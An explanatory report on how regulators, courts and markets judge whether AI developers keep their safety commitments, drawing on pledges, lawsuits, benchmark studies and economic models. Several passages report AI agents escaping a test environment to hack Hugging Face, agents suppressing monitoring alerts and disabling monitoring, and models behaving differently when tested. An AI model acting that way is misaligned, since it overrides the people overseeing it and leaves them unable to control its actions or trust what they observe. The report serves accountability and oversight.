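# Enforcing AI safety commitments: how regulators and markets separate real safety from display

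## What AI safety commitments are and how they can be empty

An AI safety commitment is a developer's public statement of what it does, or will do, to keep its AI systems safe. Most of the important ones come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some commitments are promises, for example to test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Others describe the present, for example that a company's chatbot refuses illegal requests. Regulators, customers and investors act on these statements, though they can rarely check them from inside the company. Courts, auditors and large buyers can hold a developer to its commitments, but only if they can tell real commitments from empty ones.

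### The forms a commitment takes

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, made eight voluntary pledges to the White House. For example, they promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models for dangerous abilities, and to protect model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the pledges carried no penalty and that nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept them. In September 2026, six technology companies signed another voluntary accord at the White House.

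A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it assesses severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises extra safeguards for any model it rates high-risk in an area such as cybersecurity. Developers publish a system card with a particular model to describe that model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI published one in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as high-risk in cybersecurity.

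Marketing claims include anything a company tells the public about its product's safety, whether in an advertisement or in an executive's remarks. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, has maintained that Grok obeys local laws and refuses illegal requests, according to Anews' *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026).

Terms that a company agrees with a regulator bind it most tightly. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it wanted to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. California's attorney general agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI lets a safety committee of the nonprofit's board halt a model's release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit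 it. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court.

### Four questions

An AI safety commitment is genuine when the claim is specific enough to be false, the developer took the promised step, the step works on the system people actually use, and an outsider can check all this. It is performative when the developer maintains it for its effect on an audience while the practice or the system falls short of it. Many commitments are neither. A developer may do exactly what it promised but publish no proof, or it may fail, say so and fix the problem.

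The California agreement contains a vague commitment and a checkable one a few lines apart. OpenAI agreed to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", which almost any measure would satisfy. It also agreed that within a year at least one director besides the safety committee's chair would sit only on the nonprofit's board. Delaware obtained a matching term, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The deadline fell in late October 2026, and anyone with a list of directors can check whether OpenAI met it. In September, OpenAI had not yet named the director, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign coalition critical of the restructuring.

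The White House pledges are mostly vague. Signatories committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and Wang and colleagues had to break the text into thirty yes-or-no tests to score companies. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time so, read literally, it allowed a company that stayed behind its rivals to sign without taking on any obligations. Advertising can be even vaguer. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that eight states allege OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people; OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it had introduced age-based protections. "Safe" on its own may be what lawyers call puffery, praise too vague to test, whereas a claim that parents can switch on a particular control can be shown to be true or false.

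Whether the developer took the promised step is a question of fact, but often only the company has the evidence. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified in Musk v. Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. His testimony is decent evidence that the committee has real power over releases. The public learned of the requests through a lawsuit, and Not For Private Gain notes that details of when and why they were made are still missing.

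A safeguard can also exist in some versions of a system but not others. The California Attorney General's November 2026 *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges that the company builds safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them from models it is still training and testing. If so, OpenAI could accurately describe ChatGPT's safeguards while a more powerful model in its laboratory lacks them.

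To judge whether a developer keeps its commitments, outsiders mostly depend on what it chooses to publish. Wang and colleagues counted only the companies' own disclosures, so a zero in their results can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and some may have had security reasons for not disclosing more. Similarly, OpenAI committed to reviewing its framework at least once a year, and by September 2026 the text was seventeen months old. This suggests it may have missed a review, but outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI could have reviewed the framework and decided to change nothing.

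### Four kinds of gap

The most obvious way a safety commitment can be empty is that the company doesn't take a step it promised. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of this over its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against deceiving people or sabotaging safety research when a model has a high cybersecurity rating, and the group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI may well be right, but it is still responsible for the ambiguity because it wrote the framework.

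Monitoring is a clearer case. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". California alleges in its lawsuit that the company had assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major laboratory has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards.

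xAI's restriction on Grok's image generation is an example of a step that, if the allegations are right, did not work. In December 2025 xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, opened image generation and editing to all users, and people used it to make sexualised pictures of others without their consent. The company then restricted the feature to paying users. Oregon and Virginia allege that users kept making such images, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Virginia alleges in its complaint, quoted in Outlook India's *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'*, that the restriction "simply made that generation profitable". According to the Oregon Attorney General's *Oregon AG suit against Grok to protect children* (2026), xAI had publicly assured consumers of robust protections. The company's Safety account on X called the creation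 of such content "abhorrent", blamed users who broke the terms of service, and wrote that it had tightened Grok's protections during the year.

A developer can also bring its promises closer to its conduct by quietly weakening the promises. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with European rules and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers' safety frameworks. The coalition Not For Private Gain compared it with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and found it weaker. OpenAI had committed to work with third parties on evaluations, but under the new document it "may solicit and obtain input". The Preparedness Framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the new document is largely limited to models it deploys externally. The new document also omits the commitment to stop further development of a model that reaches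 critical capability. However, OpenAI has not withdrawn the Preparedness Framework, and it paused some training and evaluation when its model Astra approached the critical level in cybersecurity. But under the California law, OpenAI can be penalized for breaching the weaker document, not the Preparedness Framework.

An empty commitment is hardest to detect when a model behaves well only under test. Some models can tell when someone is evaluating them, an ability researchers call test awareness, and may behave differently with ordinary users. The developer can then report the test results accurately and still misrepresent the product, perhaps unintentionally. In October 2026, OpenAI reported a related problem in which agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Where agents can do this, a clean monitoring record is weak evidence of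 good conduct.

### Honest failure and knowing misstatement

The law often treats a safety failure differently from a misstatement about safety, even if both cause the same damage. A sandbox (a sealed test environment) that breaks because of a flaw nobody knew about is a failure, whereas a company that knows its sandbox leaks but keeps telling the public it is secure is making a misstatement.

Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, includes claims of negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation (PPC Land, 2026). To prove negligence, a plaintiff has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the maker of a dangerously defective product can be liable however careful it was. Fraud normally requires proof that the speaker knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. In response to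 the eight state suits that followed in October, OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve it.

Knowledge can also affect the penalty. Virginia seeks $2,500 for each "willful violation" in its Grok case, and New Mexico seeks $5,000 for each in its own suit, so both states have a reason to prove what the company knew.

That proof usually lies in internal records. In Not For Private Gain's account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July; the company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, days before the attack. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI has described it as a "warning shot" for the world, as the Los Angeles Times' *California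 sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported. The dates suggest that staff had warning signs, which supports a claim of carelessness, but they do not prove that whoever spoke for OpenAI in public knew the assurances were false. According to the complaint, OpenAI also told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The total also does not show what OpenAI knew when it gave each assurance.

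### Who can act

- The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel a company to produce documents, sue over deceptive claims, and bind the company for years through a consent order, a settlement whose breach brings penalties.
- The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can sue companies and executives who mislead investors, including by AI washing, meaning false or inflated claims about a company's AI.
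- State attorneys general can seek injunctions (court orders to do or stop something), civil penalties and the surrender of profits; California's can also seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*.
- The European Commission's AI Office can demand information from makers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models under the EU AI Act, with the Commission's power to fine behind it.
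- Data protection authorities can order a company to stop using personal data unlawfully and, in Europe, fine it a share of its worldwide turnover.

The Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that the FTC confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Two weeks later, the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for information, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the demands cover marketing materials as well as safety incidents and safeguards. An investigator needs both kinds of information to compare a company's claims with its practice.

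### Chronology

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies make eight voluntary pledges to the White House; eight more sign in September | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2024 | Developers sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul | Wang and colleagues |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | Brookings |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI agrees terms with California's attorney general | California Attorney General |
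| January 2026 | 35 attorneys general call on xAI to block sexualised images of people without their consent | Jefferson Public Radio |
| February 2026 | The Midas Project accuses OpenAI of breaching its own framework; OpenAI disputes the reading | Fortune |
| 1 June 2026 | Florida files the first state suit against OpenAI | PPC Land |
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI discloses that its models carried out the Hugging Face attack | Not For Private Gain |
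| 30 September 2026 | The FTC confirms its investigation of AI developers | Associated Press |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT | Mint |
| 16 November 2026 | California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack | International Business Times UK |
| 23 November 2026 | Oregon and Virginia sue Musk's companies over Grok | Jefferson Public Radio |
| 1 December 2026 | New Mexico sues Musk and xAI over Grok | Anews |

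## Why an unmet safety claim can be profitable

Customers can find out how capable a model is by using it, but they learn little that way about how safe it is. A bank that licenses a coding model will know within a week whether the code runs, but not whether the developer ran the tests its safety framework promises or whether the safeguards would hold against a determined attacker. A careless developer can therefore make the same safety claim as a careful one and save the money it would take to meet it.

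### Buyers pay for average safety

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) analyzes the same problem in the used-car market. Sellers know which cars are bad (the "lemons") but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price, which reflects average quality. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price. As they withdraw, average quality falls, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

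In his numerical example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Each owner values a car at its quality and each buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car should be sold. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5. A buyer values that average car at 0.75 and won't pay 1 for it. The same thing happens at every other price, so nobody sells a car.

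The market for AI hasn't collapsed like this, because customers pay mostly for capability, which they can judge. But the argument still applies to safety, which they can't see. Akerlof observed that when buyers judge sellers by a group average, the returns to good quality go mainly to the group. A developer that spends heavily on testing slightly improves people's opinion of AI in general, but bears the whole cost. So we should expect safety work to shrink while sales continue. Honest sellers lose too, because "dishonest dealings tend to drive honest dealings out of the market", as Akerlof wrote.

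The buyer of a defective used car suffers from its defects, but much of the harm from an unsafe AI model falls on people who never bought it. For example, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, which had not bought them. AI buyers therefore have less reason than used-car buyers to investigate safety claims.

### What makes a claim informative

A careful developer would like to prove that it is careful. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) studies a similar problem, in which able workers can't show employers their ability directly. Spence calls a visible characteristic that people can choose to acquire, such as a degree, a signal. Employers can use a signal to identify able workers only if less able workers find it harder to acquire, because otherwise everyone acquires it or nobody does.

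Suppose some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the weaker workers 1 and the stronger workers only 0.5, because they find studying easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a set level of education and 1 to everyone else. If the level is 1.5 units, a weaker worker who studies nets 0.5, so he does better by taking the lower wage. A stronger worker who studies nets 1.25, so he gets the education. Any level between 1 and 2 sorts the workers correctly. Below 1, all of them get the education, and above 2, none of them do.

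Writing a safety framework costs a careless developer about as much as a careful one, so a published framework is weak evidence that its developer is careful. Letting outsiders attack a model and publish whatever they find is stronger evidence, because a careless developer expects worse findings and stands to lose more sales. The test also has to be hard enough that some developers fail it, or passing won't distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

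Spence left prominent sellers who return to the market often out of his signaling model, because a reputation for honesty can replace a costly signal. Reputation should therefore discipline frontier developers, which are among the most prominent sellers, but only if buyers eventually learn the truth. Employers in Spence's model find out how productive a worker is some time after hiring, whereas a customer may never learn that a safeguard was weak unless somebody gets hurt or an insider testifies.

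### Safety scores that rise with capability

Many of the tests that researchers used as measures of safety in 2024 largely measured general ability, even though test scores look like better evidence than a written promise. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined each of 26 chat models' results on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results on which the models differ most. The score captured about 71% of the variation in results. They then measured the correlation between each safety test's ranking of the models and the capability score's ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

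| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows fewer social stereotypes | 28.5% |
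| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get round its refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests closely tracked capability and the computing power used in training. A company could train a bigger model, do no extra safety work, and truthfully report better "safety" scores. These scores fail Spence's condition because a careless developer would get them anyway by training bigger models.

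Whether a safety metric mainly reflects a model's accuracy can depend on the formula used. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score. The Brier score adds the calibration error to a second term, which shrinks as the model gets more accurate. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone. A developer that reports an improved Brier score for its new model may therefore have made the model more accurate without improving its calibration.

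*Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* suggests that companies engage in safetywashing partly for public relations, especially under public pressure or regulatory scrutiny. It criticises Google DeepMind for reporting, as a safety measure, a part of the bias test BBQ that the test's creators had included only as a contrast to the real questions. Scores on that part had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

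A high correlation with capability makes a good score weaker evidence of a developer's effort on safety. The property still matters, because users are better off if a bigger model repeats fewer falsehoods. The negative results matter too, since they show that greater capability brought more sycophancy and more dangerous knowledge. The percentages are out of date, as they describe models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral. Ren and colleagues advised repeating the check as training methods change, and a regulator could run the same calculation on the tests that developers cite today.

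### The arithmetic of deterrence

If customers can't tell true claims from false ones, punishment has to do more of the work. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated breaking the law as an ordinary choice: people offend when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. In its simplest form, a false safety claim pays when

G > p × F

where G is the gain, p is the probability of punishment and F is what the punishment costs. Becker defined p as the share of all offences that end in conviction, so it covers every step from discovery to judgment. If there is a 40% chance that someone discovers a skipped test, a 50% chance that a regulator then sues, and a 30% chance that it wins, p is only 6%.

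A hypothetical developer with a turnover of $40 billion tells the public that it runs a certain safety test before every release, then skips the test once and gains $50 million by launching sooner. A single fine of $1 million, the most California can seek for one violation of SB 53, can't deter this even if punishment is certain, because the developer still keeps $49 million. A fine of 3% of turnover comes to $1.2 billion, which deters once p, the chance of being fined, exceeds 50 ÷ 1,200, or about 4.2%. If p is 6%, the expected fine is $72 million, so skipping the test loses money on average. But if the regulator's chance of winning drops from 30% to 20%, p falls to 4%, the expected fine falls to $48 million, and skipping the test becomes profitable again.

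Even when the fine is small, other consequences can make an unmet safety claim unprofitable. In the table below, the delay costs the developer $300 million and lost customers cost it $400 million, or 1% of turnover. The figures are invented for illustration.

| What happens after a finding against the developer | Total cost | Probability needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| One $1 million fine | $1 million | Cannot deter |
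| 100 violations at $1 million each | $100 million | 50% |
| One $1 million fine and a court-ordered delay | $301 million | 16.6% |
| The same, plus lost customers | $701 million | 7.1% |
| Fine of 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | 4.2% |
| Fine of 3% of turnover, delay and lost customers | $1.9 billion | 2.6% |

The way a court counts violations can therefore matter more than the fine for each one. If a skipped test counts as one violation, the $1 million fine is trivial, but if each misled customer counts as a separate violation, the total could be ruinous. The table probably understates the effect of losing customers, who can leave as soon as they read about the skipped test. With a 40% chance of discovery, the expected loss from their departure is $160 million, more than three times the gain, even if no regulator sues. This assumes that customers care enough about the test to leave.

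The simple condition also assumes that the developer keeps its $50 million. In a version of Becker's model that FindLaw sets out, a convicted offender loses the gain as well. The claim is then profitable only when (1 − p) × G is greater than p × F. With a $1 million fine, the developer is now deterred if p exceeds 98%, whereas even certain detection would not deter it if it kept the gain. With the $1.2 billion fine, the threshold falls only from 4.2% to 4.0%. When most violations go undiscovered, a large fine is therefore still needed to deter them, even if regulators also take back the profits.

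The right size for the fine is harder to determine. In *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, Friedman (1981) wrote that economic analysis seems to favour an expected punishment equal to the damage done, whoever the offender is. On that view, a rich company shouldn't pay more merely because it is rich. But the fine must exceed the damage when authorities catch only some violators. If p is 5%, damage of $50 million calls for a fine of $1 billion. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, counted this problem among the basic questions of the field. Friedman argued that matching expected punishment to damage and the rival principle of "enough punishment to deter" are both special cases of a broader rule, which also counts the cost of changing the punishment. The damage from a skipped safety test may be nothing or may be enormous, and a regulator can seldom estimate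 it. A fine tied to turnover is crude, but it keeps F large compared with what a big developer could gain.

Raising the probability of a penalty (p) may work better than raising its size (F). Becker reported a common view among people with judicial experience that the likelihood of conviction affects offending more than the severity of the sentence does. In his model, this is true of offenders who like risk, and a developer racing its rivals to a release may well be one. The model also treats a company as a single decision-maker. But an executive whose bonus depends on the launch date gains from skipping a safety test, while the shareholders pay the fine.

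### What silence should tell a buyer

A developer can avoid the risk of a false claim by making no claim at all. In theory, this shouldn't help it much. Suppose four developers score 90, 70, 50 and 30 on a safety test, and each can publish or withhold its score but can't fake it. If none publishes, customers assume the average, 60, for each. The developer with 90 gains by publishing. Customers then expect an average of 50 from the remaining three, so the developer with 70 publishes, and then so does the one with 50. Only the developer with 30 stays silent, and customers can infer from this that it scored worst.

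Economists call this unravelling and associate it with Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who published on it in 1981. In a lecture quoted in Athenarium's *Cars and lemons*, the economist David Autor called it essentially the inverse of the lemons principle. Good products drag down the price of bad ones if sellers can disclose quality credibly and cheaply.

Disclosure often hurts the developer, because test results can help attackers or rivals. If publishing sets each developer back the equivalent of 15 points, the one with 50 would net 35 by publishing. It does better by staying silent alongside the developer with 30, because customers then can't tell the middling developer from the worst one and credit each with the average of 40.

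Unravelling also fails if customers don't notice that anything is missing. If they still assume 60 for any developer that publishes nothing, the developers with 50 and 30 both profit from silence. This is probably normal among consumers, since few people choosing a chatbot know which tests its maker could have published. A regulator or a large buyer can list those tests and ask about each one.

Finally, a silent developer may have nothing to publish because it never ran the test. In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) built a model of corporate environmental claims around this uncertainty and reached a surprising result about punishment.

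### When punishing selective disclosure backfires

Lyon and Maxwell defined greenwash as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social record while withholding the bad, to create an overly favourable image. One of their examples is Royal Caribbean, which promoted its advanced wastewater treatment although it had installed the system on only 3 of its 26 cruise ships. In another example, American electric utilities joined a voluntary federal programme that let them report only their successful projects. Between 1995 and 2003, participants reported falling greenhouse gas emissions while their actual emissions rose.

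The company in the model has two activities, each of which succeeds with probability r. A success adds u to the company's value, and a failure adds a smaller amount, d. For each activity, the manager has probability θ (theta) of learning the result in time to report it. He can withhold results but can't lie, and he wants to maximise the company's market value. If he reports a success and leaves out the other activity, an activist investigates. With probability α (alpha), the activist exposes any failure the manager has hidden and imposes a penalty P. The activist punishes only selective reporting, so a company that reports nothing pays no penalty, however bad its results.

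The key case is a manager who knows of one success and one failure. If there is no penalty, he reports only the success. Once the expected penalty αP reaches u − d, the most he could gain by hiding a failure, he reports either both results or neither, depending on what the market already expects. A company with a good reputation (a high r) gains little by announcing a success and loses a lot by admitting a failure, so it says nothing. A company with a poor reputation reports both, because the market expected the failure but not the success. The penalty eliminates greenwash, but it leaves the public knowing less about the better company than it would without the penalty.

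At this penalty, the company discloses everything if r is below 1/(2 − θ) and nothing if r is above it. Suppose r is 0.8. If θ, the manager's chance of learning each result, is 0.5, the threshold is 0.67 and the company discloses nothing. If θ is 0.9, the threshold rises to 0.91 and the same company discloses both results. A company known to monitor itself well can't plausibly blame its silence on ignorance. Lyon and Maxwell therefore argued that audits work better on companies with good internal systems for measuring their impact. But in their model, managers have no incentive to install such systems, because doing so takes away the excuse. Lyon and Maxwell saw this as a reason for governments to encourage them.

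The evidence that pressure produces more disclosure is stronger than the evidence that it silences good companies. Lyon and Maxwell cite research showing that major oil companies, on average, doubled the space their annual reports gave to the environment after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. A study of thousands of companies based in 46 countries, summarised for LSE (2016), likewise identified scrutiny from civil society as a key influence on selective disclosure. For the claim about silence, Lyon and Maxwell rely mainly on their model and on interviews in which managers worried that promoting their good works would look self-serving. Attention has not ended greenwash either. Lyon had expected it to decline, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Lyon studies how major companies disclose information to the public*, but a surge in the early 2020s surprised him. Related research summarised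 in the University of Michigan's *Brownwashing* found that companies were more likely to greenwash if they were seeking regulatory approval for new projects or were growing, as frontier developers certainly are.

The central mechanism applies well to AI because developers only partly understand how their models behave, and outsiders can't tell whether a missing result means that a developer hid a failure or never ran the test. The developer with the best reputation for safety has the most to lose by publishing a mixed result. If its own testing is also patchy, the theoretical model predicts that heavier penalties for selective claims will make it publish less.

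Other assumptions fit less well. The manager in the model can't lie, but a real developer can claim to have run a test that it skipped. Silence also protects an AI developer less, because SB 53 obliges frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, and a developer that says nothing can still face claims of negligence or strict liability. A developer can still make its promises vaguer. OpenAI's second framework, which Not For Private Gain judged weaker than the first, fits that pattern, although one document isn't enough to show that the fear of penalties caused the change.

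The activist in Lyon and Maxwell's model follows a fixed rule, but an attorney general can choose whom to sue and could go easier on developers that report their own failures. Reporting them currently looks risky, because California's complaint draws on incident reports that the state says came from OpenAI itself. Other developers might conclude that they should keep fewer records, and enforcement would then leave everyone less informed, including the developers. A duty to run and log a standard set of tests would remove that option, because a developer could no longer explain its silence by claiming ignorance.

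## How far developers have kept their commitments

Several research groups have tried to measure how many of their safety commitments developers keep. The most detailed research covers the pledges developers made to the White House in 2023.

### The White House pledges

Wang and colleagues based each of their thirty tests on a direct quotation from the pledges. The seventh pledge, for example, became four tests: whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. To pass the first, a company had to name such a team and show that it had given the team adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

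The researchers counted only what each company had published by 31 December 2024 and ignored press reports, leaks and outside analysis, so each company controlled its own score. Two researchers scored all sixteen companies on thirty tests and agreed on 363 of the 480 results, or 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call the 75.6% substantial agreement, but two scorers who each say yes about half the time will agree on about half the tests by chance. The pledges were evidently hard to interpret even after the researchers had broken them into smaller parts.

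The average company scored 53%. OpenAI passed 25 of the 30 tests and came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Pledge | Tests | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images so that people can identify them | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and safety | 7 | 64% |
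| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because Wang and colleagues report two different scores for how well Palantir, a data-analysis company, protects model weights. They give it 0% in their text, which makes the average 17%, and 100% in their table of results, which makes the average 23%. The pledge ranks last with either average.

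The top result, 92%, is high partly because many of the companies don't make models that produce audio or images, so they passed without doing anything. The eight that do averaged 83.9%, still the best result for any pledge.

All sixteen companies had published what their models could do, but only five had published safety evaluations, and only seven had shown that they red-teamed their models internally. We should expect this if customers pay for capability and can't see safety, because companies would then advertise what their products can do even without a pledge.

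The study can't show whether the pledges changed anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. The two extra months probably don't explain the gap, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the pledges better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places, but they are also the largest developers in the sample, with the most staff to write safety documents.

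### The Seoul promise

The commitments developers made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 are easier to check because one had a deadline. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which they would consider a risk intolerable. According to the law firm Freshfields, the thresholds were due before the next summit, held in France in early 2025. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

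Sixteen companies signed at first, and the number later grew to twenty. Twelve have published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Six published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight failures, presumably because it includes IBM and Samsung.

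Publishing a framework didn't necessarily fulfil the promise either. In February 2025, just after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the original sixteen, including Meta and xAI, had not delivered everything they promised.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. A firm commitment ("we will") scored higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and the Emirati company G42 with 24%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers work for SaferAI, which had helped write G42's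 framework. They disclose this, but it's a reason to treat G42's score with some caution.

Nuclear operators have had decades to develop their practices, so AI developers' low scores against their standard are no surprise. It is fairer to compare each developer with what the others have already written. A framework that combined the best provision for each criterion from the twelve developers' frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is largest in governance, where such a framework would score 75% and the median developer scored 20%. Better governance doesn't depend on new science, yet the median score for appointing an executive responsible for risk was zero, and seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit.

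### Grades for safety and for openness

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, looks at more than frameworks in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. They had evidence on 37 indicators, gathered up to 3 June from public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

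Anthropic scored highest, with a C+ (2.66). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each received a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D− each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which includes its strategy for keeping control of much more powerful systems. Z.ai, which had signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu AI, had still not published a framework more than a year after the deadline.

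The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the panel broadly agreed. Some indicators also concern a company's opinions more than its practices. One is whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025, but a developer could reasonably refuse to sign the statement and still test its models carefully.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much a developer discloses about its main model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators covering what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and what happens after its release. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para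 40 pontos* (2026). IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, xAI and Midjourney disclose nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks.

The fall from 58 to 40 probably overstates how much more secretive developers became. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the researchers made several indicators stricter in 2025 and scored four companies for the first time. Without two of those newcomers, xAI and Midjourney, the average would have been about 45.

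### Models released without a safety report

Anyone can check whether a developer published a system card with a new model. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without one, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, as Stelling and colleagues point out. In August, xAI published the card and the final version of its framework, which omitted the specific capability thresholds in the earlier draft. Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded those draft thresholds. xAI had never adopted the draft as its final policy, and it may have removed the thresholds for reasons unrelated to these results.

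OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, a case that EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* also lists. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so didn't need its own system card. This explanation has some basis, because the White House pledges covered only models more powerful than those that already existed. However, OpenAI itself decides which of its models count as frontier models, and customers interested in GPT-4.1's safety had the same use for test results under either label.

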